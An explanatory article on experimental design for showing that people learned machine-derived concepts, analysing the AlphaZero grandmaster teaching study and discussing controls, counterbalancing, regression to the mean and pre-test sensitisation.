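# How to design experiments that show people have learned a concept from a machine

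## What would count as learning a concept from a machine?

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Programs like this may depend on regularities that no player has noticed, and a small research field tries to extract them and teach them to people. A *machine-derived concept* is a reusable piece of knowledge that researchers extract from a machine, or that the machine discovers, and that researchers then offer to people. Testing whether anyone has learned it requires an experiment, which is easy to get wrong. Someone who scores better after the lesson may have remembered the examples, tried harder, or guessed what the experimenter hoped to see.

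### What a concept is, and who has it

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge. They use "knowledge" to mean information that helps with a task. For example, a person who has grasped the concept of a beak can pick out the beaks on birds. They use "unit" to mean that the concept contains no irrelevant information. They choose to make this testable by requiring that a concept can be passed to another agent (a person or a program) and help that agent solve a task. Teachability is therefore part of the definition, so a regularity inside AlphaZero that nobody could pass on would not qualify, however much AlphaZero's play depended on it.

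They ran this test on programs before people. For each candidate concept, they collected *prototypes*, chess positions whose solutions use the concept. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of those positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The paper also divides human knowledge (*H*) and machine knowledge (*M*) into three regions: what both have (M∩H), what only humans have (H−M), and what only machines have (M−H). Schut and colleagues criticize most work on interpreting AI systems for staying within M∩H, and they aim for M−H instead. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a strong move that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

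To decide whether a chess concept belongs in M−H, Schut and colleagues checked whether they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The filter is sensible, but it measures games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and no human takes part, so it can't establish that a particular grandmaster lacks the concept or couldn't quickly work it out. They acknowledge that novelty in chess is partly subjective, since a new idea may be closely related to known ones such as sacrificing a piece.

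In an experiment on learning, the relevant boundary of H is the limit of what the participants know. Showing that a concept is new to humanity is a separate task. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught merge sort, a standard method for putting items in order, to people with no background in programming. Computer scientists have known merge sort for decades, but the participants could still learn it from a machine, and an experiment could show that they had.

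### Michie's three levels

The demand that a machine should teach people is older than AlphaZero. In 1988 Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, distinguished three levels of machine learning. A *weak* learner makes better predictions as it receives more data. A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in a symbolic form that people can read, such as rules. An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches its hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than they would have by studying the data alone.

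*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Meta-DENDRAL, a program from a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s. It learned rules for interpreting mass spectra, the measurements from which chemists infer the structure of a molecule. Meta-DENDRAL would be at the strong level if people could understand its rules. It would be at the ultra-strong level if chemists who had studied those rules interpreted new spectra better than chemists who had spent the same time on the same spectra without them. *Learning to Play* (2026), on reinforcement learning and games, places AlphaGo at the weak level, along with most of modern machine learning.

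Summaries of Michie sometimes leave out the comparison. *Learning to Play* describes the top level only as the ability to teach the hypothesis to a human, whereas Ai and colleagues keep the requirement that the person must do better than by learning alone. The comparison makes the criterion useful. Nobody can observe understanding directly, and an explanation that looks clear to its author may help no one, but an experimenter can count correct answers on new cases with and without the machine's help.

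### Measuring what the machine adds

The simplest design measures what people can do before the teaching, with a *pre-test*, and again afterwards, with a *post-test*. In *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutors for the GRE (an admissions test for graduate study), students took a pre-test, spent an hour in their assigned condition, and took a post-test with different questions. The learning gain is the post-test score minus the pre-test score, in percentage points. The tutors saw each student's pre-test mistakes but never the post-test questions, so they could not coach students on those questions.

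A gain alone does not show that the teaching worked, because people improve with practice. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some of them could ask an AI for help. The 75 participants who never asked for help improved from 2.03 to 3.86 correctly placed objects per minute, a rise of 90%, although they had only practised and seen the solution after each puzzle.

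A *control group* deals with this. Its members take the same tests but do not receive the ingredient being studied, so practice raises scores in both groups and does not account for the difference between them. *Random assignment* means chance decides who joins which group, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. *SLATE* (2026), a test of AI-made slides for language teaching, randomly assigned thirty learners to three groups of ten. The groups' average scores at the start were 16.2%, 16.5% and 17.1%.

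Excluding participants carelessly can undo this balance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment that excluded everyone who solved fewer than 3 of 12 practice problems on fractions. Weak participants could meet this threshold only if they were in the AI group, where they could use the AI's answers, so the remaining groups were no longer quite comparable. The paper points this out and addresses it in a second experiment.

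With these pieces in place, Michie's comparison becomes a formula. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, call it the explanatory effect:

$$E_{ex} = (\text{mean score of people taught by the machine}) - (\text{mean score of people who studied the examples alone})$$

Both means are calculated from people's answers to new cases, which the experimenter draws at random. People answer these cases after a brief study period, when they can no longer see the study material. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) specify in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* that the two groups must be separate random samples from the same population. If the value is statistically significantly different from zero, a positive value means that the machine's explanation helped, and a negative value means that it did harm.

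Suppose there are two groups of forty people, and everyone answers twenty fresh cases. The taught group averages 13 correct (65%) and the self-study group 11 (55%), so E_ex is +10 percentage points. If both groups scored 40% on the pre-test, the taught group gained 25 points, but 15 of those would have come from the examples alone. Reporting only the gain would make the machine's contribution look two and a half times as large as it was. If the self-study group had instead scored 70%, E_ex would be −5, and the explanation would have left people worse off than no explanation, even though the taught group still gained 25 points.

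An *effect size* expresses a difference relative to how much individual scores vary. If the scores in this example have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 10-point difference is half a standard deviation, written d = 0.5. A *confidence interval* gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The method for calculating a 95% interval produces a range that contains the true difference in 95% of repeated experiments. Here the interval runs from about 1 to 19 points. With ten people per group and the same averages, it would run from about −9 to 29, and researchers could not tell whether the explanation had helped.

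The formula assumes that the explanation contains something beyond the examples. In the chess work of Schut and colleagues, the lesson for humans consists only of positions and AlphaZero's chosen lines, without any words. A group that studied the same solved positions without an explanation would have received the identical lesson, so E_ex would be zero by construction. In such a case the comparison group has to study something different, for example solved positions that do not share the concept.

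### Five claims in one sentence

"People learned a concept from the machine" can mean at least five things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the evidence leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People do better on the cases from the lesson | Scores on those cases before and after | They may have memorised the answers |
| People do better on unseen cases | Different cases of equal difficulty in the pre-test and post-test; a control group that takes both | They may have become better at the task in general |
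| The gain comes from this concept | A group with equally good teaching on examples that share no concept; test cases where the concept misleads | They might have found the concept unaided |
| People would not have found the concept themselves | A group that studies the same examples for the same time without the explanation | The gain may fade |
| The gain lasts | A further test on new cases after a delay, for every group | People may have practised in between |

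These five do not form a single sequence in which each requires the one before. It makes little sense to credit a particular concept until people do better on unseen cases, but people can learn a concept that they would have found without the machine, and they can forget one that they needed the machine to find.

Experimenters test learners on *held-out items*, which are cases that require the taught concept but that the learner has not seen before. How much these items differ from the lesson matters a lot. *Near transfer* is using a concept on new cases of the same kind, and *far transfer* is using it in a task that looks different or belongs to another domain. The learners in *SLATE* averaged 36.0% on near-transfer questions and 15.1% on far-transfer ones. Even near-transfer cases need to be chosen carefully. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li,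 Bianchi and colleagues (2026) chose follow-up puzzles in the board games Connect Four and Othello that shared strategic themes with the first puzzle but had a different best opening move, so a player who only repeated the remembered move would get it wrong.

Attributing the gain to one concept is harder, as the program-to-program tests by Schut and colleagues show. They trained one student network on prototypes of a concept and another on random positions from AlphaZero's games, then tested both networks on both kinds of position. The concept-trained network did better on the random positions as well as the concept's own, so part of its gain looks like a general improvement at chess. If they had tested only the concept's positions, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the concept.

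Experiments with people must also account for *priming*, a general shift in what they look for. After a series of puzzles with strange solutions, a player may start to prefer strange moves and be right more often without having learned any specific idea. Schut and colleagues concede that priming could account for some of the improvement they saw in four grandmasters, though they think it less likely in players who search for non-obvious ideas all the time. A comparison group would be better evidence than this argument from plausibility. That group could be taught a *sham concept*, using lessons that match the real ones in form and effort but whose examples have nothing in common. Another check is a *foil*, a test case that resembles the taught ones but in which the concept gives the wrong answer.

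To show that people would not have found the concept themselves, an experiment needs a *self-study control*, the group in the second half of the E_ex formula. The novelty filter for M−H can't replace this control. A pattern may be absent from centuries of human games because nobody put the right twelve positions side by side, and a good player who sees them together may find it without further help.

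Finally, *retention* means that the gain is still there after a delay. What learners do during that delay is therefore part of the experiment. In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (2026), 89 statistics students had the same first session with an AI tutor before researchers randomised them to different kinds of follow-up, including enforced recall of the material and self-directed study.

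### Praise, fluency and assisted scores

Much of what circulates as evidence of learning from AI supports none of the five claims.

People's approval of an explanation, or of their own progress, is the weakest evidence that they have learned a concept. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) reports that 18 learners rated their understanding of AI 5.7 points higher after a course of AI-assisted learning (43.3, up from 37.6). The paper gives an effect size of 0.96, which divides the average change by the spread of individual changes; dividing by the spread of people's scores would give roughly 0.6. Both figures measure only a change in self-assessment. Approval from an outside judge is no better as evidence. Ai and colleagues had language models grade explanations, but in a trial with 144 participants, the highly graded ones gave people no detectable advantage over self-study.

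How fluently someone describes a rule may not show whether they have learned it. Ai and colleagues (2020) draw on a distinction from psychology between explicit knowledge, which people can inspect and communicate, and implicit knowledge, which they gain through practice and cannot put into words. A person may therefore have the skill without being able to describe it. The same paper also cites studies of the reverse, in which learners could not benefit from verbal information without a concrete problem in front of them.

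In one chess position from Schut and colleagues, most players would press the attack on Black's king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back rank to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues roughly label the concept as dynamic piece manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies. Anyone can repeat the label after one reading. It is harder to recognise the positions in which the slow plan beats the obvious attack, and the only way to test that is with positions people haven't seen. Players' descriptions of the concept are still worth collecting, because two players may find the same move for different reasons, which can't be seen from their scores.

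Scores achieved with a machine's help are weak evidence of learning, even when they measure performance on a real task. Li and colleagues gave 111 Othello players a chat assistant that knew the best next move, while another 100 played without one. Players with the assistant finished with an average of 27.26 discs, against 21.52 for those without it. On later puzzles that everyone played unaided, the difference shrank to 0.25 discs, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.58 to +1.09 and an effect size of 0.08. On a board of 64 squares, that interval makes a benefit of much more than one disc implausible, which is more informative than reporting only "no significant difference". Players who had used the assistant still rated themselves higher, and those who scored well with it tended to score worse later.

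Other experiments had similar results. In the logic puzzles of Wu and colleagues, performance in the middle phase overpredicted later performance for people who had used the AI and underpredicted it for people who had not. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so this result does not prove that asking harmed them. The fraction experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* compared an AI group with a control group. Participants with AI solved more of the first twelve problems, but after losing access to it they solved fewer than the controls and skipped more.

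## What did the AlphaZero experiment with four grandmasters show?

Schut and colleagues tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to four top grandmasters. The players attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers and then attempted new puzzles. Together they found 13 of 52 solutions before studying the answers and 24 of 51 afterwards. How much this improvement means depends partly on where the puzzles came from.

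### From a line of play to a vector

AlphaZero has two parts, which McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) describe in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. A neural network takes a position, calculates a probability for each possible next move, and estimates how the game will end. A search procedure applies the network repeatedly to look ahead along many possible lines of play. The network starts with random settings, and training on games that AlphaZero plays against itself adjusts them so that the network predicts the results of the search and of the games.

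Each layer of the network turns the position into a long list of numbers, called activations. McGrath and colleagues looked for known human concepts in these lists. For example, they recorded whether the player to move still had both bishops in each position, then fitted a linear formula to predict this from the activations. They could at least partly recover many human chess concepts this way, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games. But the method can only find concepts that somebody has already named.

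Schut and colleagues needed a method that works without names. They assumed that when AlphaZero selects one line of play over another, there is usually some reason for it. So they took the line that AlphaZero's search selected from a position and a line that the search had rated lower, and recorded the activations at every step of both. Then they looked for a list of weights, the concept vector *v*, that gives the selected line a weighted total at least as high as the worse line's at every step:

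$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t\le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ stands for the activations *t* steps into the selected line, $z_t^{-}$ for those in the worse line, and $\lVert v\rVert_1$ for the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. Minimising that sum pushes most weights to zero, which makes the vector *sparse*. This is how the paper implements its requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. (Read literally, an all-zero vector meets the conditions, so in practice the selected line has to win by some margin.)

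Suppose a network had only three activations. In the selected line, they are (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 5, 4). In the worse line, they are (2, 1, 3) and then (3, 2, 0). At each step, the first activation is the same in both lines. The third is lower in the selected line at one step and higher at the next. Only the second activation is higher in the selected line at both steps, so the vector (0, 1, 0) separates the two lines. The real problem has the same form, but with up to 16,384 activations in a layer.

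AlphaZero may also choose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, so the researchers reversed the inequality for those cases. They ignored pairs of lines that the search had rated about equal, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also added worse lines that branch off one move later, two moves later and so on. Each extra comparison rules out more vectors, so the remaining one is less likely to be noise or a mixture of several ideas.

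Two further choices aimed the search at advanced ideas. First, the researchers used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. (With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker.) Second, they chose layers in which AlphaZero's games seemed to contain more than human games do. In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, against 7,857 for grandmaster games. The same count for the board positions was almost equal, 728 and 730, so a greater variety of positions doesn't explain the difference. It is therefore plausible that the layer contains ideas missing from human games, though an extra direction isn't necessarily a useful idea.

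### The two filters

This procedure produces many vectors, some of which capture known ideas or fit only a single position. The researchers first filtered them with the teaching test. The student was a weaker checkpoint, a copy of AlphaZero saved partway through its training. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes by running AlphaZero's search on other positions and keeping those in which the vector separated the selected line from a worse one. They trained the student on a random selection of the prototypes to bring its move probabilities closer to the finished program's, then counted how often the two picked the same move on the remaining prototypes.

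Student networks learned faster from a concept's prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. One student had been saved after 16,000 steps of training. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought it to a level that would have taken another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues link that figure to their rule for choosing the student, which was the latest checkpoint that agreed with the finished program less than one-fifth of the time. The figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 97.6% of the concepts couldn't be taught, since many of them may have had no suitable student.

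The second filter tested novelty. The researchers extracted the main directions from the activations of human games and, separately, from those of AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector out of *k* directions from each set:

$$\text{novelty}(v)=\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2$$

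The first term is the error that remains after reconstructing the concept as well as possible from human games, and the second is the same error for AlphaZero's games. A concept passed if the difference was positive for every value of *k* tested. After this test removed its 27.1%, about seventeen of every thousand candidates remained. The test depends only on the sign of the difference, so a concept could pass even if human games reconstruct it almost as well as AlphaZero's do.

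### Three phases

Each of the four participants has held a world championship title of some kind and ranks in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. The journal paper does not name them, but a blog post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, lists them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

In Phase 1, the pre-test, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In Phase 2, the lesson, they saw the same puzzles with the lines that AlphaZero had calculated. In Phase 3, the post-test, they tried to solve four unseen puzzles for each of the same concepts. The published total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player counts the Phase 1 puzzles twice, so a player with three concepts saw 24 different puzzles.

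The researchers split the puzzles randomly between Phase 1 and Phase 3. They never labelled the concepts or told players which puzzles belonged together, so players had to notice what the positions had in common. Each grandmaster worked on different concepts, because the researchers couldn't know in advance which ones people could learn and wanted to try as many as possible. In total, they tested thirteen concepts, each on one person.

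*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper that Schut, Tomašev and colleagues released in 2023, describes the procedure in more detail. Players worked at home, with two hours for Phase 1, one for Phase 2 and two for Phase 3. With twelve puzzles, that is ten minutes for each test puzzle and five for each solution in the lesson. Because the players were at home, the researchers had to trust them to keep to the time and not use chess programs.

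Players explained their thinking, and the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. This guards against lucky guesses, but it requires someone to judge the reasoning, and a judge who knows whether an answer came before or after the lesson may grade the later one more generously. The "right" move was the one AlphaZero chose, which no one has proved to be the best.

### The counts

All four players found more of AlphaZero's moves after the lesson.

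| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |

Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6% for the fourth player, which would be correct if the player had solved 7 out of 16 puzzles in Phase 3. Phase 3 had 15 puzzles, so the gain is nine percentage points.

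The Phase 3 scores are close together, between 42% and 58%, while the Phase 1 scores range from 0% to 38%. So the large differences in improvement come mostly from where the players started. The first player improved most but may not have learned most, because that player had different concepts and puzzles from the others, and a starting score of 0% could not fall.

Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports this gain as statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12, but that error is hard to reconcile with the published counts, which imply at least 0.3 by the usual formula.

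Two findings seem fairly secure. The grandmasters missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves before the lesson, so the puzzles called for choices that elite players don't usually make. They still missed more than half after the lesson.

### A concept that one grandmaster may have learned

In one Phase 1 puzzle, White has to choose its ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3 (9.Be3), a natural choice because it brings a piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the same bishop two squares further, to g5 (9.Bg5).

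AlphaZero's move seems at first to achieve very little. Black drives the bishop away by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop goes back to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that the black pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

That pawn is part of the shelter for Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Schut and colleagues report that White is better after this trade if the pawn is on h6, and lost if it is still on h7. The trade looks bad by the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a knight and bishop are worth six together. The blogger on Lichess gives another reason for the bishop's detour, which is that Black would like to advance another pawn to f5, and this is less effective once the h-pawn has moved.

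The solution to a second puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2. In one of AlphaZero's lines, White later gives up the pawn in front of its king to gain space, against the usual advice to keep pawns and protect the king. The grandmaster missed this solution too and, after seeing it, called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural".

This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles in Phase 1 and two of four in Phase 3. Schut and colleagues speculate that this is a sign people can learn the concept. They describe the concept loosely, as tactical threats against the opponent's weak points that serve long-term aims, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. They admit that it's not obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They also compared the concept's vector with those of known chess ideas and found links to gaining space and recapturing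 pieces, which fits these lines but would also fit many others.

A score can go from 0/4 to 2/4 without any learning. If the grandmaster could have solved exactly two of the concept's eight puzzles from the start, a random split would put both in Phase 3 in 15 of the 70 possible splits, or about 21% of the time. Among thirteen concepts, one or two such jumps wouldn't be surprising, although this kind of luck should produce falls as often as jumps.

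### A concept that did not take

Schut and colleagues' preprint also describes a concept that the grandmaster did not seem to learn. The player found one of the concept's moves, 33.g4, but missed another, 18.a4. Both are pawn advances by White, but on opposite sides of the board and at different stages of the game. A beginner who saw the two moves side by side would have little idea what they were meant to illustrate, and the grandmaster may have had the same problem. The player may have found 33.g4 for ordinary reasons unrelated to AlphaZero's concept.

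The contrast with the 9.Bg5 concept is weaker than it sounds because each test has only four puzzles. Each puzzle is worth 25 percentage points, so a single move can decide whether a concept looks learned.

Scores fell on two concepts, perhaps because the lesson was confusing or the Phase 3 puzzles were harder. Schut and colleagues also mention overthinking. After an hour of surprising solutions, a strong player may well reject a simple, correct move. They acknowledge in the preprint that some puzzles had flaws, which adds more noise to such small counts.

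### What else could explain the gain

Schut and colleagues call the work a proof of concept because the sample is so small, and their research group calls it a "preliminary human study" in its summary. They note that the puzzles varied in difficulty, which a random split of eight puzzles does little to even out. They also concede that priming may have affected the results.

Their reply, that elite players look for counterintuitive moves anyway, is partly convincing, but in the 9.Bg5 puzzle a grandmaster chose the natural move and was wrong. Phase 2 then showed each player a dozen or more solutions, most of which that player had missed. The answers were also likely to be surprising, because the positions were selected from those on which even two very strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed. A player who learned only to distrust their first idea could plausibly have scored higher on many of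 the thirteen concepts.

The blogger on Lichess also objects that strong players often know an idea and see it in the position, but reject it because they overlook an important move several steps later. For example, every grandmaster knows that provoking a weakness in front of the enemy king can be useful, but the player may have missed that White can safely lose its queen after 9.Bg5. On this view, the Phase 1 errors come from weaker calculation, and the Phase 3 gains could come from calculating longer before giving up on a strange move.

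The players' written reasoning might help settle this, but the researchers haven't released individual answers, for privacy reasons. The dispute also shows a problem with the study's definition of a concept. If what is new in AlphaZero's play is a judgement about when a familiar idea works, then learning the concept means getting that judgement right, which people do partly by calculating. That would make the blogger's objection somewhat weaker, but it would also make it harder to say that the grandmasters acquired an idea they had lacked.

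Kramnik's relationship with the research team may also matter. He co-wrote the 2022 paper by McGrath and colleagues with five of the six researchers behind this study. He had already examined AlphaZero's play in depth and presumably knew what his co-authors hoped to find. Readers can't tell which row of the results is his, or whether this affected his answers.

The experiment bears mainly on one of the five claims that "people learned a concept" can contain, that people do better on unseen cases. The Phase 3 puzzles were new, so the players can't have remembered the answers. But no control group took both tests, so some of the gain may come from practice or from easier puzzles. The results also don't show that the gain came from particular concepts, because nobody studied a sham concept and there were no foils on which the taught idea would fail. No group looked for the ideas without AlphaZero's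 lines, so these players might have found them unaided. There was also no delayed test to show whether the gain lasted.

### Responses and related work

Nobody appears to have published a replication by October 2026. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that the AlphaZero analysis covered only standard chess. The paper studies a different chess network, which plays standard chess at grandmaster level but drops close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. A program's skill can thus depend heavily on familiar arrangements. It is unknown whether AlphaZero's concepts also depend on them, or whether a grandmaster who had learned one of the concepts could use it in Chess960.

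Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested how well language models explain a chess program's moves. They showed each model four positions that followed from a good move and four that followed from a weaker one, and asked it for a property that separates the two groups. Then they applied the property to 24 unseen positions. Eight of these were lookalikes, which also followed from the good move but came after a later mistake had lost the advantage. The score was the property's accuracy on the type of position it handled worst.

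With direct prompting, the eight models averaged between 3.1% and 17.3%. One proposed a rule that checked only whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's was on a5, which fitted all the examples but failed on every lookalike. A method that first builds a collection of general chess ideas raised the averages to between 17.4% and 29.6%.

Grandmasters know too much chess to propose a rule like that one. They still had to work out each concept from four solved puzzles, without being told which four belonged together, and many ideas will fit four positions. Press and Golubev didn't teach anyone, so their results can't show whether people make the same mistake. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and preferred those from the new method in 59.9% of 232 choices (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%).

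Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles, which they call prototypes, from the human experiment. Another team could therefore give them to new players and add the missing comparison groups without access to AlphaZero, whose code and games remain proprietary. Extracting new concepts would require a different program, such as Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero.

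## How should the tests before and after teaching be built?

The grandmasters found 25% of AlphaZero's moves before the lesson and 47% afterwards. Testing the same people before and after can't show how much of that rise the lesson caused. Campbell and Stanley's 1960s methods text, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, uses this design as a "bad example", worth running only when nothing better is possible.

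### What else can raise the second score

Scores may rise after teaching only because the post-test is easier. Chess sites rate puzzles on the same kind of scale as players, treating each attempt as a game between the solver and the puzzle. Under the standard Elo formula, a solver rated 200 points below the pre-test puzzles should solve 24% of them. If the post-test puzzles were rated 100 points lower, the same solver should solve 36% without having learned anything.

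People also improve with practice. Campbell and Stanley report that newcomers to intelligence tests gain three to five IQ points on a second test, even if nobody tells them what they got wrong. In *StudentBench*, the students without a tutor reviewed their marked pre-test for about five minutes, then watched unrelated videos for the rest of the hour. They still gained 7.8 percentage points, about half the 14.9 points gained by students with human tutors.

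Scores can also change because time passes between the tests. People may warm up, which raises the second score, or get tired, which lowers it and can hide real learning. Outside events can interfere too. Campbell and Stanley describe a 1940 study in which students' attitudes shifted while they read Nazi propaganda, but France fell during the same period, which could also explain the shift. For a chess player, the event might be a tournament or a week of preparation with an engine.

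If a judge has to assess players' reasoning, the judge's standards may also change between the two tests. Campbell and Stanley suggest shuffling the answers from both tests and marking them without knowing which test each came from.

A less obvious cause is *regression to the mean*. A very low score usually reflects some bad luck as well as low ability, and the bad luck is unlikely to repeat. Campbell and Stanley give an invented example in which scores average 10 on both tests and correlate at r = 0.5. People who scored 7 on the first test average 8.5 on the second, although nobody has learned anything. If scores are equally spread out on both tests, the rule is:

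$$\text{expected second score} = \text{mean} + r \times (\text{first score} - \text{mean})$$

In the same data, people who scored 7 on the second test averaged 8.5 on the first, so anyone who grouped people by their second score would conclude that this group had got worse.

Selecting concepts by their pre-test scores can also cause regression to the mean. Suppose a grandmaster has a 25% chance of solving any puzzle and the lesson has no effect. The grandmaster will score 0 out of 4 on the pre-test for about 32% of concepts. An experimenter who keeps only those concepts, because the grandmaster seems not to know them, should expect an average of 1 out of 4 on the post-test, a gain of 25 percentage points from selection alone.

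Schut and colleagues don't report choosing concepts this way, so regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the overall rise. But it still makes singling out one player or concept afterwards risky. Campbell and Stanley warn that when a whole group improves, the people who started lowest tend to seem to have gained the most, and the grandmasters' results fit that pattern.

Finally, a pre-test can alert people to what a lesson is about. Campbell and Stanley give the example of a film against prejudice that also contains a love story. Viewers who have just answered a hundred questions about antisemitism may notice a message that other viewers miss. Their learning is real, but it might not happen without the pre-test. The grandmaster experiment is an extreme case because its lesson consisted of the answers to the pre-test. A player who has spent ten minutes on a position may learn more from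 its solution than someone seeing the position for the first time.

### Swapping the two sets of items

Experimenters can correct for tests of unequal difficulty by *counterbalancing* them. Half of the participants take test P before the lesson and test Q after it, and the other half take Q first. Suppose Q is 6 points easier and the lesson raises scores by 10 points. People who take P first gain 16 points and people who take Q first gain 4, so the average gain is the correct 10.

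*StudentBench* used two forms of each test and randomly assigned which one students took first, so the orders were not balanced in every group. Of the 79 students who had a human tutor for the verbal test, 57 took form P first and 22 took form Q first. With that split, a 6-point difference between the forms would distort the average gain by 2.7 points. The paper adjusts for test form when comparing AI with human tutors, but its published model for comparisons with untutored students does not include that adjustment.

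Counterbalancing requires at least two people per concept, and the grandmaster experiment had only one.

### A control group

A randomly assigned control group removes the effects of practice, fatigue and regression, but counterbalancing doesn't. Campbell and Stanley point out that "no lesson" never quite describes a control group, since its members do something with the time. The experimenter is comparing the lesson with that activity.

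The second experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, with 667 participants, carefully matched the conditions for its AI and control groups. The AI group had an assistant in a sidebar and lost it before the final problems. Because losing a sidebar might itself disrupt people, the researchers gave the control group a sidebar showing solutions to the pre-test, which participants had already seen, and removed it at the same point.

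Random assignment also doesn't help if all the taught participants share a session and something unusual happens in it. Campbell and Stanley mention a disruptive joke or a fire across the street. They recommend running participants individually and mixing taught and control sessions over the same period.

Dropouts are another problem. Campbell and Stanley prefer to analyze everyone who took both tests, including people who skipped the lesson. This makes the lesson look weaker, but it avoids comparing only the most diligent participants who were taught with all of the controls. *StudentBench* excluded 186 sessions because students had barely used their AI tutor. This rule could only affect the AI group, but it seems to have done little harm, since restoring 184 of the sessions moved the adjusted difference between AI and human tutoring from −0.58 to −0.43 points.

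### Checking whether the pre-test changes the result

An ordinary control group can't show whether the lesson works only for people who have taken a pre-test, because everyone has taken one. In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed using four randomly assigned groups, two of which skip the pre-test. Here are some invented post-test scores:

| | Lesson | No lesson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-test | 47% | 37% |
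| No pre-test | 40% | 35% |

Among people who had no lesson, taking the pre-test raised scores by 2 points, which is a practice effect. The lesson raised scores by 10 points for people who took the pre-test and only 5 for people who didn't. The pre-test therefore doubled the lesson's effect, and an experiment with only the groups in the top row would not have shown this.

*Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults* shows how to analyse such an experiment. The researchers first checked whether the effect of the decision aid depended on the pre-test. If it didn't, they could combine the evidence from all four groups. The design can also compare two kinds of teaching. *Awareness, Understanding and HIV Stigma in Response to Undetectable = Untransmittable Messages* used it to compare two versions of a health message, and a chess experiment could use it to compare teaching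 real concepts with teaching sham ones.

It's unclear how often pre-tests affect an experiment's results. Solomon found that a pre-test made spelling lessons less effective, and Campbell and Stanley say the few other published results of their time showed either no effect or a similar weakening. More recently, *Disaster Medicine Training for Medical Students in Lebanon* found no significant difference between students who had and hadn't taken a pre-test before a course. Its conclusion that the pre-test had not affected the results seems too strong, because a month after the course, students without a pre-test averaged 1.4 points higher in the classroom version and 1.8 points higher in the online version.

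Small groups make the four-group design hard to interpret. In *The Dual Impact of Pretest Sensitisation*, a study of science teaching, the taught group that took the pre-test had nine students. They averaged 9.61 on it, and the corresponding control group averaged 7.86. This initial lead of 1.75 points was larger than the 1.33 points the taught group then gained.

Recruiting four groups of grandmasters would be unrealistic. A team could run this check on strong club players instead, and give every grandmaster a pre-test. Chess players normally try a puzzle before looking at the answer, so a lesson that works only after an attempt would still be useful to them.

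### Teaching half of the concepts

When experts are scarce, each person can serve as their own control. The experimenter tests a player on twelve concepts, teaches a random six, and then tests all twelve again with new puzzles. Practice, fatigue and a general preference for strange moves should affect both the taught and untaught concepts.

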